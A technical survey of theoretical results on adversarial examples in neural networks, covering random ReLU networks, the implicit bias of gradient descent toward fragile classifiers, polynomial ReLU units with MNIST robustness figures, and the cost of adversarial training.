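Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any input x with d numbers, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output and so the predicted class. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if it is scaled to length √784 = 28, that distance is about 1. They also trained ReLU networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones on images scaled this way. Moving an image a few units by gradient descent was enough to fool these networks on most images.

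Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, dropped the condition on narrowing layers and proved that one step is enough. Their network computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x),

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation. Each a_ℓ is 1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each w_ℓ are normally distributed with variance 1/d. The input has length √d, so its numbers have a typical size of 1.

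The proof rests on three estimates:

- The output has a typical size of about 1. Each w_ℓ·x behaves like a standard normal variable, and dividing by √k offsets the growth of a sum of k terms with random signs.
- The gradient of the output also has a length of about 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, because the second derivatives are only of order 1/√d.

The output therefore starts at about 1 and falls almost linearly, by about 1 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero after a step of length about 1. For a ReLU network with 784 inputs, the typical output and the gradient's length are both about 0.71. A step of length 1 cancels such an output while changing each input by about 0.036.

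The third estimate explains why the choice of activation matters so little. In a very wide network, that step shifts the input of a typical hidden unit by only about 0.04, and most activations are nearly linear over so short an interval. The output still changes because many units each shift slightly in the attacker's favour. This is the 2014 linear argument applied to hidden units instead of pixels, and Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as theoretical confirmation of it. But the theorem also holds for smooth, curved activations, so the near-linearity comes from adding up many units rather than from the shape of each one.

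Curvature can even bring the boundary closer. With ψ(t) = t² − 1, the typical output is 1.41 and the typical gradient length is 2, so a step of about 0.71 is enough to reach the boundary. More generally, if an activation averages zero over normally distributed inputs, its typical slope is at least as large as its typical output, and the two are equal only for a straight line.

Curvature does remove one weakness of ReLU networks, which is that a single attack direction works for different images. Bubeck and colleagues could replace the gradient with the fixed direction Σ a_ℓw_ℓ because ReLU's slope averages ½. The slope of t² − 1 averages zero, so moving in that direction helps the attack on some images and hinders it on others.

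These proofs needed limits on the width k. For ReLU, k had to be somewhat larger than d but smaller than about exp(d^0.24). *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks with a similar upper limit. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then removed the upper limit and nearly every condition on the activation. The activation must still be continuous and not constant, and its slope must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. Sigmoid, tanh, SiLU and squaring units all qualify. The proof also covers deep networks. It shows only that the function is nearly straight along the gradient, not in every direction.

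The theorem doesn't cover discontinuous units, such as step functions and k-winners-take-all, or radial basis function units, which don't compute a weighted sum. It also assumes that the activation stays fixed as the dimension grows. For a very steep sigmoid, for example, the theorem applies, but its result may hold only at dimensions far higher than those of real images.

The length of the input also matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of a shifted ReLU, max(0, t − 1). If the input has length 2.8 instead of 28, each w_ℓ·x has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold is ten standard deviations away. Nearly every unit is off and small changes to the input have no effect, but the network also outputs zero for almost every input of that length, so it cannot classify them.

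A larger limitation is that these theorems describe random networks at the start of training, before they have learned a task. Training could in principle remove the networks' weakness.

### Why training settles on a fragile ReLU network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the problem with two networks that classify the same data. Suppose there are 784 training examples, half labeled positive and half negative. Each has 28 in a different input position and zeros everywhere else.

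Both networks have one ReLU per example, connected only to that example's nonzero input. Each unit has a weight of 2/28 and a bias of −1 in the first network, and a weight of 1/28 and a bias of 0 in the second. In both networks, the unit for the current example outputs 1 and all the others output 0.

An attacker can fool the second network on a positive example by adding 0.14 to each of the 392 inputs connected to negative units. Each of those units then outputs 0.005, and together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 2.8. In the first network, the negative bias keeps all 392 units off, and no change shorter than 14 can flip the prediction. Both networks are piecewise linear and equally wide, so the difference comes entirely from their weights and biases.

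Training favours smaller weights and biases, and the second network has them. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It showed that once a ReLU network fits its training data, the direction of its weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Small weights put the boundary far from the data in a linear classifier, but not necessarily in a two-layer network.

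Vardi and colleagues proved that, on suitable data, every solution of this kind is fragile. The training examples must have length √d and be nearly at right angles to one another. There can be up to about d/3 of them if they are exactly at right angles, but only about √d if they point in random directions. With m examples split fairly evenly between the classes, one perturbation of length about √(d/m) flips the prediction on all of them. A robust ReLU network for the same data can withstand changes of order √d.

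The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, provided training fits the data. The perturbation depends only on the training set, so it transfers between networks. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, the same kind of perturbation worked with far more examples than the theorem allows. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to large training sets and test examples. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The paper proved that trained two-layer ReLU networks classify new examples well, but that a change of length about √(d/k) is enough to flip the classification of almost any example. A ReLU network with one unit per cluster, again with negative biases,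 also classifies well and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier that adds the positive centres and subtracts the negative ones. An attacker can move an example slightly along each of the k directions, and the effects accumulate. The trained ReLU network is not linear, but it is sensitive to the same k directions. This is probably the closest theory comes to confirming the 2014 explanation for trained networks. In this account, however, the fragility comes from the solution that training finds, since a robust solution with the same units exists.

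Real images fit the assumptions poorly. Two examples of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, but in the experiments by Fawzi and colleagues, the nearest training image of the other class was on average about half that distance away for digits and even closer for photographs. The proofs also cover only two-layer networks and rely on homogeneity, which means that multiplying all of a ReLU network's weights and biases by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with sigmoid, tanh or SiLU units lack this property, so the proofs do not apply to them.

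### A polynomial ReLU

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) asked whether a different activation would lead training to a robust solution on similar data. Their data have K subclasses, such as the individual digits within the classes "even" and "odd". The subclass centres μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1 and are exactly at right angles to each other, with a little random noise around each. The training labels give only the class.

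Each unit in their network has an output weight v and computes

v · max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, its output equals the ReLU's multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. If the angle is 60 degrees and p = 3, the output is a quarter of the ReLU's. The unit therefore responds mainly to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

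Min and Vidal compared two classifiers that such networks can represent. One has ReLUs pointing in the average direction of each class, and the other has polynomial units pointing at each subclass centre. Both classify unaltered examples well if the noise is small enough, but they differ sharply in how well they resist adversarial examples.

Take 100 subclasses, 50 in each class, and an input at the centre of a positive one. The averaging classifier adds up the input's components along the positive centres and subtracts those along the negative centres, for a score of 1. An attacker lowers each positive component by 0.01 and raises each negative one by 0.01. The score falls by 100 × 0.01 to zero, after a change of length only 0.1. With p = 3, the score of the second classifier after the same change is

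0.99³ − 50 × 0.01³ = 0.97,

because cubing makes the small components negligible. Fooling it takes a change of about 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres. In general, the averaging classifier gives way at 1/√K, while the second classifier's limit does not depend on K.

To resist adversarial examples, a network whose units each point at one centre must also suppress small responses, using either curved units or the negative biases of the earlier constructions. If the units were ordinary ReLUs without biases, a change of 0.14 would still fool the network.

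Training favours small weights, which may explain why p affects what it finds. When averaging units fit the 100 centres, half the sum of squared weights is about 14 for p = 1, 100 for p = 2 and 707 for p = 3. With a separate unit for each centre, it is 100 for every p. Averaging therefore gives the smaller total for ReLU units (p = 1) and separate units give the smaller total for cubic ones (p = 3), while the totals are equal at p = 2.

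Min and Vidal reached a similar conclusion by studying the start of training, when the weights are tiny and mainly change direction. Suppose a unit's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with one centre and 0.4 with another in the same class. With p = 1, both centres pull on the unit equally, so it turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are proportional to 0.8 and 0.4, the same ratio as the cosines, so the balance between the centres doesn't change. With p = 3, the pulls are proportional to 0.64 and 0.16, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre. The drawback of a very large p is that the unit barely responds to most inputs and passes back almost no gradient, much like a distant RBF unit.

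The theorem about robustness applies to the two constructed classifiers. Min and Vidal only conjectured that training reaches them, assuming very small starting weights, a wide network and plenty of data. They proved part of the early training behaviour for a simplified training set of the exact centres. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and ten subclasses, the trained networks closely matched the conjecture, and the cubic network was much more robust. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper titled *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*. GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the type of data used here, so at least part of the conjecture may now be proved.

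*Feature Averaging* (2024) also supports the account of ReLU. It proves, in a related setting, that gradient descent tends to make each hidden unit's weights a weighted average of the useful features, even though robust networks exist.

Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden units to recognise the ten MNIST digits, using ordinary starting weights and no adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

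| Attack and budget | ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Max norm, 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Max norm, 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Straight-line distance, 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Straight-line distance, 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |

These are among the better results for a less linear unit without adversarial training, and the networks lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. Krotov and Hopfield had claimed that rectified polynomials resist adversarial examples better than ReLU but gave no figures, which these results provide. But the best network's accuracy fell to 63.7% at a max-norm budget of 0.1, a third of the 0.3 used in many MNIST tests. Polynomial units also have almost no slope just above zero, so some gradient masking is possible, and Min and Vidal do not report a transfer attack or a gradient-free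 attack, which could help detect it.

The experiments also support the polynomial units better than the theory behind them. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, the polynomial units did not learn individual digits, yet the networks were still more robust than ReLU networks. In the ten-digit test, much of the gain came from moving to p = 2, the threshold in the theory. In another test, the networks sorted photographs of objects into ten groups, each a meaningless mixture of object types. The polynomial units again did better, but they processed features from a fixed, pre-trained network rather than pixels.

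### Quadratic units and the slope of the task

Robustness also depends on how steep a function the task requires. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) studies networks trained to reproduce a quadratic function of normally distributed inputs, assuming unlimited data and a width proportional to the input dimension. It measures fragility by the average squared length of the network's gradient, relative to that of the target function.

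When gradient descent trains all the hidden weights of a network of squaring units, the network learns the target's largest components, one per unit. Suppose the target is 2x₁² + x₂² − 3 and the network has one unit. It learns 2x₁² − 2, which has a relative error of 0.2 and a relative squared slope of 0.8. These always add up to 1 in this setting. A wide enough network has no error and exactly the target's slopes, so the network can learn a flatter function only by being less accurate. This may be relevant to the quadratic networks of 2014, which resisted adversarial examples only when they fitted their training data poorly.

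The same trade-off appears when the hidden weights stay random and only the output weights are trained. In narrower networks, the activation affects both error and slope. For a broad class of activations, this effect disappears as the width grows much larger than the number of inputs, and only the match between the random weights and the target matters.

Dohmatob and Bietti also studied "lazy" training, in which the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. For squaring units, they report that the initial random function leaves the test error unchanged but adds its own slopes to the trained network. These two claims conflict for wide networks, because a network with no error computes the target function and so has the target's slopes. Random starting weights could still make a network fragile if training fails to cancel the initial function, but this result does not show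 that training fails to do so.

This analysis concerns regression and average slopes, so it does not give the robust accuracy of a classifier. A classifier can be steep near its boundary and flat around the data, and the networks with negative biases nearly are.

### Changing the loss instead of the unit

The theorems on fragile solutions assume ordinary training. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training can reach a low loss on attacked training examples if the network is wide enough. They proved this for both ReLU and smooth activations, so the result is not limited to one type of activation function.

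The required width is far from practical. For deep ReLU networks, one condition requires the width to grow with the sixteenth power of the number of layers and with 1/τ⁷, where τ is the allowed gap from the best robust loss. With two layers, τ = 0.1 and every unstated constant set to 1, each layer would need about 650 billion units. The proof that a robust solution exists may also need a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The guarantee applies only to the training examples and the attack used in training, so a stronger attack could still succeed.
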